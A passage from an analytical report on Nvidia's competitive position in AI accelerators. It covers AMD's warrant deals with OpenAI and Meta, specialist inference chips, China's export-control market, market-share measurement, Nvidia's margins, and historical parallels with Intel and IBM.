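AMD's data-centre revenue was $8.5 billion in the quarter to 26 September 2026, against Nvidia's $107.6 billion in a quarter that ended a month later. AMD's figure includes ordinary server processors as well as accelerators, yet Nvidia's revenue from Rubin alone was more than twice as large in Rubin's first volume quarter.

Up to September, AMD had won prominent customers but had not gained on Nvidia in revenue. AMD's data-centre revenue rose 97 per cent in a year, while Nvidia's total revenue, already many times larger, grew slightly faster. According to Kovar, Su said that sales of server processors to both cloud companies and enterprises more than doubled. The rest of AMD's data-centre segment, which is mostly accelerators, must therefore have grown by less than 97 per cent.

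That could change in 2027. Fortune (2026) valued AMD's 6-gigawatt agreement with Meta at up to $100 billion, or nearly $17 billion a gigawatt. At that rate, 3 gigawatts would bring AMD about $50 billion, roughly 7 per cent of the revenue that Nvidia's forecast implies for nearly the same period.

### Shares in exchange for orders

OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several generations, beginning with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each (AMD, 2025). The first portion becomes available after the first gigawatt, and the rest as purchases grow. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, ending at $600 for the last portion, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Meta received a warrant of the same size on similar terms in February 2026.

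AMD's warrants to Meta and OpenAI covered shares worth about $155 billion at its early November share price of about $484, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). If both customers exercised their warrants in full, they would own about 16 per cent of the enlarged company. Neither had earned any shares by 26 September.

Shan and colleagues describe the arrangement as a rebate of nearly 105 per cent, meaning the shares would be worth more than the hardware. This is correct only if AMD's share price reaches $600 and the customer buys the full amount. When OpenAI signed, AMD shares cost about $165, so 160 million were worth about $26 billion. A right to shares that may never become available is worth no more than the shares, so at that day's price the warrant cost AMD's owners at most $26 billion, a discount of up to about a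 quarter on a contract worth around $100 billion.

AMD's market value rose by about $60 billion on the day of the announcement, more than twice the most the warrant could have cost. OpenAI was therefore selling AMD an endorsement as well as orders. Other buyers, and suppliers of memory and packaging, could now see that a leading AI developer expected to run its models on AMD's chips. Such an endorsement is worth billions only to a company that people doubt can deliver, and that doubt protected Nvidia.

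A warrant also has advantages over a price cut. AMD pays no cash, only the intended customers get the discount, and the warrant costs AMD most if AMD succeeds. However, Nvidia has also supported OpenAI financially, by investing $30 billion and guaranteeing site costs. Nvidia received OpenAI shares for its money, while AMD promised OpenAI shares in AMD, which suggests that Nvidia had the stronger bargaining position in 2025.

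AMD's terms have since improved. In July 2026 Anthropic agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD hardware, and AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic (AMD, 2026). Tom's Hardware notes that this reverses the OpenAI deal, in which the customer could take equity in AMD. Microsoft has also returned, after skipping two AMD generations. According to Shan and colleagues, it skipped them after poor experience with the MI300X's memory and software. If the barrier was largely doubt about AMD, it seems to be weakening as AMD delivers.

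### What a second supplier is for

In AMD's (2026) press release announcing the Meta agreement, Mark Zuckerberg called the deal an important step "as we diversify our compute". Buyers may choose AMD even when Nvidia's system is better for the job, because a credible alternative gives them bargaining power over Nvidia.

Buyers that want two suppliers have no reason to replace dependence on Nvidia with dependence on AMD, which limits how much of Nvidia's business AMD can take. They may give AMD only the work that moves easily, and Meta's order fits this pattern. Most of it is for a reduced MI455X with half the computing silicon and half the memory stacks, which Meta's infrastructure teams chose for recommending posts and adverts. Shan and colleagues report that the Meta group developing its leading AI models has no interest in that version and prefers Rubin. They also expect Nvidia's revenue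 to keep growing strongly even if AMD gains share, because the whole market is expanding.

Multi-sourcing threatens Nvidia's margin more than its position as the largest supplier. But the threat depends on AMD having systems to deliver, and TechRadar warns that HBM shortages could limit AMD's volumes.

### Chips for one kind of work

Several smaller vendors compete with Nvidia mainly on very fast inference. They replace HBM with SRAM, which is memory built into the processor. Nvidia's Rubin takes about 13 milliseconds to read all 288 gigabytes of its HBM. Groq's first chip held only 0.23 gigabytes but could read all of it in about three microseconds, so a model spread over many such chips can produce each token very quickly.

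SRAM takes up a lot of silicon per byte, which makes capacity expensive. DeepSeek-V3, at 670 gigabytes, would fit in the memory of three Rubins or two MI455Xs, but it would fill about 2,900 of Groq's first chips. It would need 16 of Cerebras's processors, each made from an entire silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. SRAM-based systems suit buyers who will pay extra for speed, such as programmers waiting for an agent to finish, but are a poor choice for serving many users cheaply.

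Martin reports that Cerebras, which went public in 2026, claims to generate up to 30 times as many tokens per second for each user as GPUs do. Its customers include OpenAI, which agreed in January 2026 to take up to 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing in a deal worth more than $10 billion. That is an eighth of the capacity in OpenAI's agreement with AMD.

Other specialists present their chips as additions to GPU systems. D-Matrix, a Californian start-up, claims up to ten times faster interactive inference when its Corsair chip works alongside Nvidia's Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. Cerebras and AMD are developing a combined system in which AMD's Helios does most of the computing and Cerebras generates the tokens quickly. This split makes sense because reading a long prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer depends mostly on memory speed. Because these chips work alongside GPUs,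 a specialist's success can also help GPU vendors sell more of them.

In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and much of the team. Nvidia reportedly paid about $20 billion, which was nearly three times Groq's valuation three months earlier and less than one month of Nvidia's profit at its October 2026 rate. By March 2026, Nvidia had presented the Groq 3 as part of the Rubin platform. A dominant vendor with this much cash can evidently absorb a new approach within months.

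The Groq deal is limited evidence of a moat, though. Nvidia paid for the technology because its own co-design hadn't produced it. The licence is not exclusive, Cerebras remains independent, and AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, another maker of specialized inference chips, so each vendor can now fill the same gap in its range. Regulators may also restrict such deals. Nvidia gave up its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after regulators objected, but combining a licence with hiring avoids some of the scrutiny of a takeover.

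Groq was also an easy case, because fast inference sells at high prices and Nvidia had good reason to want it. Christensen argues that the entrants dangerous to incumbents start with customers the leader doesn't mind losing. A cheap, slower chip for routine inference would fit that description better, and Nvidia would have to accept a lower margin to match it.

### China, where buyers had no choice

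US export controls cut Chinese buyers off from Nvidia's best accelerators in October 2022. Nvidia then made weaker versions for China, and the US government restricted several of those too. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, the last of these versions in volume production. It later allowed sales to resume, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. The controls also affected AMD, which took a charge of about $800 million in the second quarter of 2025 over the MI308, its chip for China, according to results reprinted by ChartMill.

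Estimates of Nvidia's lost share in China differ because they use different measures. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had gone from 95 per cent to zero. The research firm IDC counted cards shipped over the whole of 2025, including months before the licence requirement, and put Nvidia's share at about 55 per cent, down from roughly 70 in 2024. Chinese vendors had 41 per cent, and Huawei shipped about half of those cards. Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 66 per cent in 2024 and forecast that it would fall to 8 per cent in the following years.

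Chinese vendors grew quickly by meeting demand that Nvidia could no longer serve. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer that had lost money for years, made a profit in the first half of 2025 and reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan, more than forty times as much as a year earlier. In September 2025 Huawei published a roadmap with a new Ascend accelerator every year to 2028. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips and has a higher peak speed than Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack, but SemiAnalysis estimated that it uses nearly four times as much power. Buyers with plentiful electricity can accept that, and Huawei doesn't have to compete with better systems in a protected market.

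China's experience refutes the strongest version of the switching-cost argument, that AI developers can't work without CUDA. It is much weaker evidence about premise 3, which concerns a buyer comparing two offers. Once the government removes Nvidia's offer, a buyer will switch even if switching is very expensive, as long as that is better than having no accelerators.

Chinese companies appear to have found it hard to switch away from Nvidia. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, met persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia's for training, using Huawei's for inference. After the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, Chinese companies ordered more than two million of them for 2026, according to Reuters, though the chip was by then two years old. They still preferred Nvidia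 after three years of forced switching. Chinese customs held up the first shipments in January.

A protected home market can still help Huawei become a rival in open ones. Sales in China fund its next designs, and as Chinese developers learn to write software for its chips, switching becomes easier for later users. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) already lists Huawei beside AMD, Google and Amazon. An informative comparison would need a country where buyers could choose freely between Huawei and Nvidia at market prices. Such a country is hard to find, because the US government warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break its export rules.

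## What the market-share record shows

Published estimates of Nvidia's share of AI accelerators in 2026 run from about 60 to 90 per cent. In August, *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (夏, 2026) put it at about 90 per cent. On 13 November, *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) reported industry estimates of around 80 per cent, and on the same day Hindustan Times gave Nvidia about 60 per cent of AI computing power. Most of the difference must come from what each estimate includes, since Nvidia can't have lost a third of its market in three months.

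### Three shares from one set of chips

Suppose Nvidia ships 60 units of computing capacity in one year at a price of 1 per unit. Other firms make 40 units worth 0.5 each, keep 30 for their own data centres and sell 10.

| What is counted | Nvidia | Everyone | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Spending on all accelerators | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| Spending on accelerators sold on the open market | 60 | 65 | 92% |

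Compute share is the portion of the world's AI work that runs on a vendor's chips, and spending share is the vendor's portion of the money spent on AI chips. Estimates of 80 to 90 per cent fit spending share, and estimates near 60 per cent fit compute share. The open-market figure best reflects the position of a buyer that can't design its own chip.

Nvidia's share of the open market can fall even if no one makes more chips. If the other firms in the example sold 10 of the 30 units they now keep, Nvidia's share would drop from 92 to 86 per cent. Google now sells TPUs to outside customers, so part of any decline that analysts report for the next year or two will come from chips that Google would previously have kept.

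The choice of measure affects the concentration index (HHI) even more. If the other 40 units come from three firms that make 25, 10 and 5, the HHI for computing capacity is 60² + 25² + 10² + 5², or 4,350. If one firm has 92 per cent of the market, the index is at least 92², or 8,464, even when countless tiny firms share the rest. Akimitsu divides 10,000 by the index to get the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is 2.3 for the first figure and 1.2 for the second. Both indexes are far above the US threshold of 1,800, but a regulator would see a serious second firm only if it counted TPUs. Otherwise, the market would look close to a monopoly.

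### How Epoch AI counts chips

Most chip designers don't publish how many accelerators they ship. Epoch AI estimates the numbers for six of them, using whatever each company discloses.

| Designer | Method | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Divide quarterly compute revenue among products, then by estimated prices | Average prices, and how much revenue comes from other server parts |
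| Google | Estimate Google's spending with Broadcom, then divide by an estimated price per TPU | The price, and Google's part of Broadcom's sales |
| Amazon | Start from Amazon's figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips | Older chips, and Trainium3, which the count omits |
| AMD | Estimate the accelerator part of data-centre revenue, then divide by prices | AMD rarely separates accelerators from server processors |
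| Huawei | Combine analysts' shipment counts | Estimates for 2025 run from 200,000 chips to about 800,000 |
| Cambricon | Take unit sales from the annual report and subtract cheap chips for small devices | The chip's speed |

The estimate for Google has the most steps. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and roughly 65 per cent of it, $13 billion, came from custom accelerators. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. If Google had spent it all on seventh-generation TPUs at $12,000 each, it would have received a million chips. At $8,000, the price that one research firm estimated, it would have received 1.5 million. (The real count is higher in both cases, because Google also bought older and cheaper TPUs.)

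Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, so it is about 15 per cent low on Blackwell. Epoch AI's first estimate for Trainium2 had a larger error when compared with Amazon's own count.

Epoch AI says its 90 per cent intervals for a single chip in a single quarter mostly run about 1.5-fold in either direction. An error of that size in Google's whole total would put Nvidia's share at the end of 2025 between 60 and 69 per cent. That range overstates the uncertainty, because errors in separate quarters partly cancel. Epoch AI also leaves out accelerators from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups, which it thinks make up less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Counting them could lower Nvidia's share from 65 per cent to about 59.

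The unit of measurement adds a further error. Epoch AI chose peak 8-bit speed because AI developers now use 8-bit arithmetic widely. The conversion to H100-equivalents ignores memory, links and software, so Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. For other work, the error can be large. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for serving AI agents grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. Measuring market share by agent-serving capacity would favour whichever vendor had sold the most new systems.

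Measuring share by peak speed also ignores how much of that speed each chip sustains. If SemiAnalysis is right that TPUs sustain more of their peak than GPUs do, correcting for this would lower Nvidia's share from 65 to about 63 per cent. That change is smaller than the uncertainty in the share that comes from not knowing how many TPUs exist.

### Nvidia's share of computing capacity

Epoch AI's cumulative series counts chips sold since 2022. Nvidia's share falls from nearly 100 per cent at the start to 65 per cent by the end of 2025, when Google's share is 18 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for that split is between 4,549 and 4,838, depending on how the remaining 17 per cent is divided.

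Nvidia's 100 per cent share at the start of Epoch AI's record is misleading. For July to September 2022, the database lists about 68,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chips and 6,000 of the new H100s, but no other designer's chips, although Google had used TPUs for years. It properly includes Google's chips from 2023, and Amazon's, AMD's and Huawei's from 2024. Part of the fall in Nvidia's share therefore comes from the database adding rivals' chips, so the early years are not evidence of a collapse in Nvidia's position.

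The figure for the end of 2025 is much more reliable. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, all the chips sold by the end of 2023 made up only an eleventh of the stock two years later, so the missing early chips can hardly change Nvidia's 65 per cent share. For the same reason, a trend that starts in 2024 is more reliable than one that starts in 2022. Leaving out the Chinese vendors Huawei and Cambricon, which account for just under 4 per cent of the stock, would raise Nvidia's share only to about 67 per cent.

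A cumulative share changes slowly because it includes all past sales. The newest quarter shows a faster shift. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the second, and that the total computing capacity of its shipments doubled.

Epoch AI estimates that the whole industry sold just over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extending that trend gives a rough industry total of 5.4 million for the second quarter of 2026 and 6.8 million for the third. Google's TPUs would then have risen from about 19 per cent of new capacity to about 29 per cent in three months.

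Subtracting other vendors' estimated shares gives Nvidia about 55 per cent of the third quarter, if Amazon and Huawei kept the roughly 12 per cent of new capacity they supplied in 2025 and AMD added 3 or 4 points. This estimate extrapolates a trend and could easily be wrong by several points. If Nvidia had supplied 55 per cent of everything sold in the first nine months of 2026, its cumulative share would have fallen from 65 per cent to just over 60, close to the three-fifths reported in Hindustan Times.

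Google's third-quarter share probably overstates its position. The average TPU that Broadcom shipped was worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents, up from about 2.1 a quarter earlier, so Google was already moving to its more powerful chips. Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of July, but earned $20 billion from Rubin in the quarter to October. When two vendors change generations a few months apart, their shares shift with the timing of the releases, so a four-quarter average is a better guide than any single quarter.

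However, Chen (2026) wrote in June, in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, that Nvidia's dominance was extending from training further into inference. Both trends could occur together if Nvidia was gaining inference work from other merchant vendors while Google and Amazon ran more of their own inference on TPUs and Trainium. Nvidia doesn't publish separate sales figures for inference, so outsiders can't check the claim against its accounts.

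Vendors' shares of scarce inputs provide a test that doesn't require estimating prices or useful speed. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes estimates of the share of the world's advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon each used in 2024 and 2025. In 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would take about 60 per cent of the packaging wafers for 2026, which agrees well with a compute share of 55 to 60 per cent.

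### Nvidia's share of the money

The inputs to Epoch AI's model also give a rough revenue share for each year. The table values custom chips at what Google and the others paid Broadcom, and Amazon's chips at about $4,000 each. Nvidia's fiscal year runs from February to January.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, excluding networking | 102 | about 162 |
| Broadcom's custom accelerators | about 8 | 13 |
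| AMD's accelerators | 5 | about 7 |
| Amazon's Trainium2 | 1 | 4 |
| Nvidia's share | 88% | 87% |

Akimitsu's 86 per cent is close to these figures. Nvidia's share of revenue hardly changed in 2025, even though Google and Amazon shipped large numbers of chips, because custom chips cost much less per unit of computing.

Nvidia's share of revenue began to fall in 2026. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives Broadcom's AI chip revenue as $16.7 billion for its third fiscal quarter. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion for the fourth, which ended around the start of November, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025 and $107.6 billion a year later. Both companies' figures include networking, so they are fairly comparable. AMD's accelerator revenue was about $2 billion in the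 earlier period and $4 billion in the later one. Nvidia's share of the three companies' combined revenue fell from about 86 per cent to about 81 per cent.

Nvidia lost about 5 points of revenue share in a year when its revenue doubled. A vendor can lose share and still grow quickly if its market grows fast enough. For example, if the market for computing capacity grows from 100 units to 250 and Nvidia's share drops from 65 per cent to 55, its shipments rise 2.1-fold, from 65 units to 137.5. At a constant price, its revenue rises just as much. Nvidia's actual data-centre revenue also grew 2.1-fold in the year to October 2026.

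Prices can fall without reducing the gross margin. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as many H100-equivalents in 2025 as in 2024. Its compute revenue rose by only about 60 per cent, so it earned a little over half as much per unit of computing as the year before. The gross margin held up because Blackwell cost much less to make per unit of computing than Hopper had. Buyers got most of the benefit of the new generation.

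### Forecasts of custom-chip shipments

Nvidia's share is lowest when measured by number of chips. DIGITIMES expects vendors to ship 25.95 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, and its growth rates imply 15.8 million in 2026.

| Share of chips shipped | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 49% | 35% |
| Google | 22% | 31% |
| All custom chips, including Google's | 46% | 59% |

If DIGITIMES is right, custom chips will outnumber GPUs for the first time in 2027, and Google's market share will be within about 4 percentage points of Nvidia's. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, would still be at least 2,187 by chip count.

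These shares are based on the number of chips, not their computing power. Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, while a Blackwell has about two and a half times the H100's. If Nvidia's average chip in 2027 did twice as much computing as the average chip from everyone else, its 35 per cent of the chips would provide 52 per cent of the capacity. The forecast also depends on supplies of the scarcest parts, which the most powerful products need most.

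The companies' own forecasts point in the same direction but imply a much slower shift in revenue. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, has said that its AI business might double in 2027, and Nvidia forecasts 75 per cent growth for nearly the same year. If both are right, Nvidia's data-centre revenue will go from about 5 times Broadcom's AI revenue to a little over 4 times.

### Gross margin since 2022

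If rivals were forcing Nvidia to compete on price, its gross margin should be falling. Nvidia's results for the quarter ending each October can be compared from year to year.

| Quarter to October | Product schedule | Data-centre revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | New architecture about every two years | $3.8 billion | 53.6% |
| 2023 | Annual plan just published | $14.5 billion | 74.0% |
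| 2024 | Annual releases in eight-GPU servers | $30.8 billion | 74.6% |
| 2025 | Annual releases in 72-GPU racks | $51.2 billion | 73.4% |
| 2026 | Rubin racks in volume | $107.6 billion | 74.8% |

Write-offs make Nvidia's full-year gross margins less regular. The margin was 56.9 per cent in the year to January 2023, then 72.7, 75.0 and 71.1 per cent in the next three years. Without the $4.5 billion charge for the H20, the last of these would have been about 73 per cent. Without a $0.7 billion charge for unsold stock, the margin for the quarter to October 2022 would have been about 65 per cent.

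That still leaves a 9-point rise in Nvidia's margin between October 2022 and October 2023. The margin covers the whole company, and data centres went from 65 to 80 per cent of revenue over that year. If data-centre products had a 75 per cent margin in both years and everything else had 50 per cent, the change in mix alone would add about 4 points. Higher prices during the rush for H100s could explain the rest.

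Since then, Nvidia's October-quarter margins have stayed within a point and a half of one another, while Google and Amazon have built chip businesses worth many billions of dollars a year. This steadiness is the best evidence in the record for lasting pricing power. 夏 puts Nvidia's margin about 20 points above that of its nearest competitor. Nvidia expects a margin of 71 to 72 per cent in the quarter to January 2027. That would be a larger drop than any between these October quarters, though higher memory prices could account for all of it.

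### What the record can decide

Neither annual releases nor system-level co-design can have created Nvidia's 74 per cent margin. The margin had already reached that level in the quarter when Nvidia published its annual plan, more than a year before its 72-GPU racks shipped in volume. Data-centre revenue also grew fastest before either practice began, nearly quadrupling in the year to October 2023, because developers all wanted the same chip at once after the release of ChatGPT.

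Annual releases and system-level co-design may still have preserved Nvidia's margin. Without Blackwell and Rubin, Nvidia would have been selling Hopper chips against Google's newer TPUs, and its prices would surely have fallen. Measuring how much the annual schedule added would require knowing what Nvidia would have earned by releasing a new architecture every two years with smaller upgrades in between. Nvidia has done something close to that, so the record contains no clear contrast between the old schedule and the new one.

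The effect of the racks is even harder to isolate, because Nvidia was also on an annual release schedule in every quarter in which it sold them in volume. The shortage overlaps with both. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* still described demand as outstripping supply. Estimating the separate effects of the schedule, the racks and the shortage would require periods in which one changed and the others didn't, but all three have been present since the racks began to ship in volume about two years ago.

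Falling compute share and steady margins don't settle the matter either. Klemperer's fat-cat effect would produce both, because locked-in customers make it worth keeping prices high. So would a shortage. When Nvidia sells everything it can make at a high price, the remaining buyers take TPUs and Trainium chips, which gain share even though nobody has left Nvidia.

Comparing firms helps a little more than comparing years. AMD kept to an annual schedule, releasing the MI325X in October 2024, a year after the MI300X. According to Epoch AI, demand was unexpectedly weak, partly because the chip reached customers at about the same time as Blackwell. AMD's accelerator revenue fell from about $1.8 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to around $1 billion two quarters later, though US export controls on its chip for China also contributed. Annual releases evidently don't protect a vendor whose new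 chip is a generation behind. Google also releases chips about once a year, and designs them together with its networks and models, but it gained share over the same period. The release schedule therefore can't explain why the two firms' results differed.

Market share also responds late to a change in release schedule. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 come from designs that Google began two or three years earlier, around the time Nvidia published its annual plan. If the faster schedule has discouraged any large buyer from starting or continuing its own chip, the effect should appear in the custom chips due in 2027 and 2028, but DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027 shows no sign of it.

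## What happened to earlier leaders in computer hardware

Accelerators have sold in large numbers for only about four years, too short a time to show how a lead in them ends. Older hardware markets have much longer records. Intel led in server processors, IBM in mainframes and Cisco in network switches, each for a decade or more and with an advantage that resembles one of Nvidia's.

### Intel's fixed schedule

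From 2006 to 2015 Intel improved its processors in two alternating steps, each taking a year or a little more. In a "tick", it moved an existing design to a finer manufacturing process, which made the chips smaller and more efficient. In a "tock", it introduced a new design on the process its factories had just mastered. So Intel's engineers rarely had to debug a new design and a new process together. Nvidia followed a similar rule when it put the new Rubin chip into Blackwell's rack.

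Intel did well in the first decade of its tick-tock release schedule. AMD had launched a strong server processor, the Opteron, in 2003, but its share of server processors fell from about a quarter in 2006 to less than 1 per cent at the end of 2017. Intel's schedule was only part of the reason, since AMD's later designs were late or slow. Intel also kept to the schedule long after AMD had stopped threatening it in servers, which fits Goettler and Gordon's estimate that Intel would innovate slightly faster without AMD.

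In a filing on its 2014 results, Intel described its factories as a competitive advantage that would grow, because leading-edge factories were becoming more expensive and fewer companies would be able to both design and manufacture chips. The argument that rivals can't afford annual releases is similar.

Delays to Intel's 10-nanometre process broke its two-step "tick-tock" release cycle. Intel had planned to start making chips on the process at the end of 2015, but in the middle of that year it admitted that the process wasn't ready, according to Fox Business' *Intel Corp. Officially Kills Tick-Tock*. Early in 2016, Intel said in its annual report that it would use each process for longer, and AnandTech's *Intel’s ‘Tick-Tock’ Seemingly Dead, Becomes ‘Process-Architecture-Optimization’* interpreted this as adding a third step to the cycle. Intel had tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors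 into the same area, and too many of the chips were defective. The delay also held up new designs that Intel had made for the process. Its first 10-nanometre server processors went on sale in April 2021.

AMD spun off its factories in 2009. In 2019, TSMC made AMD's second-generation EPYC server processors on a finer process than Intel was using. They had up to 64 cores, compared with 28 in Intel's mainstream range. Intel was right that factories would become too expensive for most chip companies, but TSMC could spread the cost over many customers.

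The market research firm Mercury Research counts shipments of processors that use the x86 instruction set, which Intel and AMD share. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware (2020), *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026), and a table that Wccftech (2021) has since extended.

| Quarter | AMD's share of x86 server processors |
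|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 0.8% |
| End of 2019 | 4.5% |
| End of 2021 | 10.7% |
| End of 2023 | 23.1% |
| End of 2025 | 28.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 35.5% |

AMD needed about four years from EPYC's launch in mid-2017 to reach 10 per cent of the server processor market, even though its chips ran the same software as Intel's, so buyers had almost nothing to port. ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC Market Share Gains in 2018 Our Take* (2019) calls servers a "slow-moving market". Large organizations test new hardware for months, and many waited to see whether AMD would deliver a second and third generation. Some of the delay in adopting Nvidia's rivals that people attribute to CUDA may instead come from the same caution.

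The damage took even longer to appear in Intel's accounts. Revenue set a record every year from 2016 to 2020. Gross margin was 62 per cent in 2017 and still 56 per cent in 2020, but fell to 43 per cent by 2022, seven years after Intel admitted the delay. AMD now expects about $17 billion of revenue in the last quarter of 2026, more than the $15 billion to $16 billion Intel forecasts for itself, according to TechRadar's *AMD says it will outsell Intel for the first time*.

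Intel's decline in server chips showed up earlier in its share of revenue than in its share of units. According to Khan's *Intel Server & Client CPU Market Share Has Seen A Huge Drop*, Intel had 97 per cent of both units and revenue at the start of 2019, but 72 per cent of units and 61 per cent of revenue by the third quarter of 2025. In early 2026 AMD had 33.2 per cent of units and 46.2 per cent of revenue, so its average server chip sold for about 1.7 times as much as Intel's. AMD had taken the most profitable orders first. Nvidia's rivals, by contrast, have so far gained a larger share of computing capacity than of revenue.

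Mercury's count also leaves out a change in what buyers wanted. Shilov (2026), in *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*, attributes the rise of servers with Arm processors, a rival to x86, largely to GPU clusters. Revenue from those servers includes the price of the GPUs, so the 45 per cent greatly overstates Arm's share of processor spending. But much of the money that once went to Intel's server chips now goes to Nvidia's systems, and Intel would have lost it even if its 10-nanometre process had been on time.

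Nvidia is less likely to fail the way Intel did. Intel's factories failed while its rival's supplier did not, but a serious fault in TSMC's newest process would hurt AMD and Google as well as Nvidia. Intel had more time to recover, though, because AMD had no competitive server chip for two years after Intel's delay became public. If Nvidia missed a generation now, buyers could turn to Google and AMD at once, to the extent that those companies had chips to sell.

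### IBM and the makers of compatible machines

IBM is the best test of whether co-design and switching costs protect a leader, because rivals copied its hardware closely enough to remove most of the cost of switching.

In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of very different sizes that could run the same programs. Until then, a company that outgrew its computer often had to rewrite its software for the next one. IBM spent about $5 billion on the project and developed the processors, storage, printers and operating systems together. *Supplementary Materials for “Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry”* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999) describes the management structure IBM created to coordinate technical decisions across all these products. Customers could now move cheaply to a bigger IBM machine, but switching to another vendor became more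 expensive with every program they wrote for System/360.

The first companies to challenge IBM made single parts. In 1965 Telex began selling tape drives that plugged into IBM computers, and in 1968 Memorex began selling disk drives, both for less than IBM charged. IBM cut its prices and moved some of the disk drives' control circuits into the computer. IBM regarded this as integration, but Telex sued it for monopolization. Telex won at trial in 1973 but lost on appeal in 1975.

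Gene Amdahl had been System/360's chief architect. In 1975 his company delivered a mainframe that ran IBM's operating system and IBM customers' programs unchanged. IBM responded in 1977 with a new model and large price cuts. Magnuson, another maker of compatible mainframes, started that year and went bankrupt in 1983 after IBM again released new models and lowered prices.

Whenever IBM changed its mainframe design, makers of compatible machines had to learn what had changed, redesign their own and persuade customers to wait. European regulators reduced this disadvantage in 1984, when IBM agreed to tell competitors about its interfaces soon after announcing a product. Amdahl and Hitachi competed for many years, but both abandoned compatible mainframes in 2000, when IBM moved to a 64-bit design. So opening the interface helped customers bargain but didn't end IBM's dominance, and an order to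 open NVLink might have the same effect.

IBM kept its mainframe customers, though at much lower prices. Louis Gerstner, who became chief executive in 1993, recalled in his memoir that mainframe processing cost $63,000 a unit when he decided to cut prices and less than $2,500 seven years later, a fall of about 37 per cent a year. Cheaper chips made much of this possible, but IBM had lost about $16 billion over the previous three years and could no longer keep the savings for itself.

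IBM's losses came from a change in computing that had little to do with the compatible makers. *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999) argues that the real competitors in this industry are platforms, the hardware and software standards on which buyers and sellers have settled. A new platform rarely wins by competing directly with an established one. It starts with users whom the old platform serves badly, grows there without having to overcome switching costs, and later becomes good enough to take over the old platform's work. The paper calls this indirect entry. Minicomputers began in laboratories and personal computers on individual desks, and by about 1990 networks of small machines were doing jobs that companies had once bought mainframes for.

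IBM's own personal computer set the standard in 1981, but Intel supplied the processor and Microsoft the operating system, so IBM couldn't steer the platform as it had steered System/360. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this divided technical leadership. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) also traces IBM's difficulty to the company itself, because its mainframe and PC businesses shared assets, such as its reputation with corporate customers, but needed to use them differently.

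Google's TPU followed a path much like indirect entry. For years Google used it to run its own programs, so it didn't need to win over CUDA users, and only later offered it to others. Unlike the minicomputer, the TPU does the same job as the leader's product, so it didn't have to wait for its technology to improve enough for more demanding work.

Nvidia's hold on its customers is also weaker than IBM's was, because AI developers replace their models often, while a bank might run the same accounting program on its mainframe for thirty years. IBM led the whole computer industry for about 25 years after System/360, and it still leads in mainframes 62 years after that launch. 24/7 Wall St.'s *IBM beats Q3 2026 estimates as Software drives revenue to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that IBM's mainframe revenue fell 20 per cent in a year. It had risen about 60 per cent the year before, after a new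 model came out, so it was still nearly 30 per cent higher than two years earlier.

### Cisco's largest customers

Cisco's customers were the same companies that now buy from Nvidia. For most of the 2000s Cisco took around 70 per cent of the money spent on Ethernet switches, which direct traffic between computers. It designed its own chips and wrote its own software, and generations of network engineers earned certificates in using its commands.

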